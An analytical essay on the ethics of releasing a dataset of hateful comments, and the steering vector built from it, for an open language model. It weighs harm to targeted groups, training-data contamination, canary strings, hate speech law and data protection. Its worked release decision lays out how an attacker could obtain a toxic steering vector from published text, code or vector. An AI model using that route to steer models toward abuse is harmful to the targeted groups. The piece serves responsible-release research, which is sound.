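The natural defence of publishing is that it mentions hateful words rather than using them. Someone who shouts a slur uses it to degrade a person, while a linguist who quotes it in a study mentions it without making any claim about the people it describes. Waldron's argument concerns the message that a group's standing is in doubt, and a researcher who labels a comment "hateful" expresses the opposite judgement.

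This defence works only while the label stays attached to the data. A search engine can show one comment without the heading that condemns it, and a troll can copy the comment back to the forum it came from. Quoting a hateful comment also doesn't remove all of its effect on a reader. Kirk and colleagues cite research showing that people who see a false headline become more likely to accept its claim, even when they know it is false. That research concerned misinformation, so it is weak evidence about insults. But many hateful posts make false claims, such as that a minority commits most of the crime in a town.

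It is also unclear who should judge whether a mention is harmless. Kirk and colleagues argue that people who receive abuse understand its harm better than those who don't, and warn that researchers from outside the targeted group can come to treat degrading text as mere data. A team could ask members of that group before it publishes, although one or two people can't consent for everyone.

Waldron's account supports limits on display more than limits on possession. A file that a researcher has to find, download and open does little to harm anyone's sense of standing in public, but a web page that shows sample rows to every visitor is more like the poster. A team that takes the argument seriously would therefore turn off previews and put a warning before the download, which it could do without refusing anyone access.

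For the paper itself, Kirk and colleagues recommend a content warning at least a page before the first example, quotations that are clearly set apart visually from the authors' own words, and placeholders instead of slurs and group names. Placeholders don't work in a contrast set, because the model would process different tokens and produce different activations. A team could publish sentences with blanks and give the missing words only to people who apply for them. That might work for slurs, but it wouldn't hide the meaning of a polite sentence that is hateful as a whole.

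### Later training corpora

Developers collect web pages to train new models, so a public contrast set may end up in a later model's pretraining data. This would probably have almost no direct effect on that model's toxicity. At 30 tokens each, 500 comments come to 15,000 tokens, while the 4chan experiment used billions. Even the 364,261 artificial posts of Calabrese and colleagues would make up about 0.002 per cent of a corpus of 550 billion tokens.

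The greater danger of publishing the comments is that it could make measurements less reliable. If a model has memorised the comments, its activations may partly reflect familiar wording instead of hate, and a test on the same comments won't show how the model handles new ones.

Studies of ordinary benchmarks suggest that such overlap is often small. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found no case where hosting a dataset on the web had put both its test items and their labels into C4. *FLUX* (2026) compared about 62 million documents with nine benchmarks and found 243 that overlapped. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), nine of twelve tests had matches for fewer than 0.3 per cent of their items in every corpus sample. All three searched for shared wording, so they would miss paraphrases, and none looked at contrast sets of hateful text. Real posts may also reach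 a corpus from the site where they first appeared, whether or not a research team publishes them.

One remedy is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the team places in the file. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that an auditor can use it to test whether a model was trained on the file. The standard measure, exposure, compares the marker with the N strings that could have been chosen in its place:

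exposure = log₂ N − log₂ (rank of the marker)

The rank is 1 if the model assigns the marker a higher probability than every other string. With a million possible strings, rank 1 gives an exposure of about 20, which would be very unlikely by chance. Rank 500,000 gives an exposure of 1, which could easily happen by chance.

A canary string detects training on a dataset but doesn't prevent it. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a canary protects the data only if developers know about it and filter for it. Anyone who wants the data can delete the canary. If the canary appears in the hateful comments but not the civil ones, the difference of means used to build the steering vector will include a direction for the canary, so the team should keep it out of the text that the model reads.

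Filters that search for shared wording work even if the developer doesn't recognise a marker, but they need a copy of the text to compare against. If a team withholds the text entirely, developers can't use these filters to remove leaked copies. The team could avoid this problem by giving the text only to the developers.

Encrypting the archive keeps the text from web scrapers that don't open locked files, and the team can print the password beside the link so that people still have access. This reasoning is plausible but needs testing. A team could post two harmless files with different canaries, one encrypted and one not, and check later models for both. Encryption stops protecting the text once someone posts an unlocked copy.

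### Conference rules and law

Conference rules leave most of the decision to authors. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reproduces the NeurIPS question about safeguards, along with its guidelines. The guidelines ask authors to release high-risk models with safeguards such as terms of use, access restrictions or filters. They also state that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and ask for a best-faith effort. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for language research, has adopted a code of ethics that asks professionals to consider whether others will use their work responsibly. Neither the guidelines nor the code forbids publishing hateful text.

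Hate speech law mostly depends on purpose and context. A 2008 European Union framework decision requires member states to punish intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, including incitement by distributing texts. A labelled research dataset would rarely meet that description. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code restricts the distribution of such material more broadly but makes an exception for research and teaching. A research exception may not protect someone who downloads the data and reposts it for another reason. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hateful speech, with narrow exceptions such as true threats.

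Data protection law is often the tighter constraint. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a post is personal data if someone can trace it to a living person, even without the username. Article 9 gives extra protection to information that reveals ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, all common subjects of hateful posts. Article 9 allows research on such data where EU or national law provides for it, and Article 89 requires safeguards, including using no more data than the research needs. These safeguards are easier to maintain when only approved researchers have access than when anyone can download the data.

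### A worked release decision

Suppose a team has collected 500 hateful and 500 civil English comments from the same public forum. Three annotators labelled each comment. The team used a short program to compute a difference of means for one open model with 8 billion parameters, then tested which layer and coefficient worked best.

| | Text | Vector | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a malicious user gains | Little, since similar comments are public | A few minutes of computing, and the tested settings | Little, since the method is public |
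| What a defender gains | A check on labels and dialects; vectors for other models | Tests of side effects; a detector for hateful output | A way to repeat the method on other text |
| Whether the team can undo release | No, though it can delete its own copy | No | No |
| Whether a gate would hold | For a time, with few recipients | Not if the text and code are public | No, because others can rewrite it |

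The vector has the clearest direct use for an attacker, but publishing it helps them less than it might seem, because anyone who can install it can probably also compute one. The tested layer and coefficient save more effort, since finding settings that keep the model's output readable takes trial and error. Most papers report these settings anyway.

Withholding one artefact achieves little because there are two routes to a working vector. A person can download it, or can run the code on the text. In logical form, with V for the vector, T for the text and C for the code, steering is possible if

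V or (T and C)

If the team withholds only the vector, an attacker can rebuild it from the comments and the program. If it withholds only the comments or only the program, an attacker can use the published vector directly. To prevent both, the team has to withhold the vector and at least one of the other two. Even then, an attacker can substitute another collection of comments for the team's and a published program for its code.

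In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) followed the second route for a harmless purpose, using sets of 10,000 to 16,000 machine-written texts to build vectors for seven kinds of discussion question, first for a Llama model and then for a Gemma model. A vector fits only the model it came from, so publishing the texts while withholding the vector would still let attackers build their own vectors, including for other models.

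In this example, the team could reasonably publish the code and the vector but restrict access to the text. The restriction would be meant to protect the people who appear in the comments and those the comments attack, while still letting other researchers check the labels. It would do almost nothing to prevent toxic steering, and the team should say so. The team could also publish each dialect's share of each half of the dataset and the rate of agreement between annotators, so that any reader could look for the most likely labelling problems.

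The decision could be different if the comments are in a language with few public datasets and contain coded insults that current filters miss. An attacker could not easily find a substitute for the text, and the vector might help a model produce abuse that it could not produce well before. Moderators would also gain more, because they need examples of those insults to train a filter. The team should then restrict access to the vector as well as the text, and send both to moderators who work in the language before publishing the paper.
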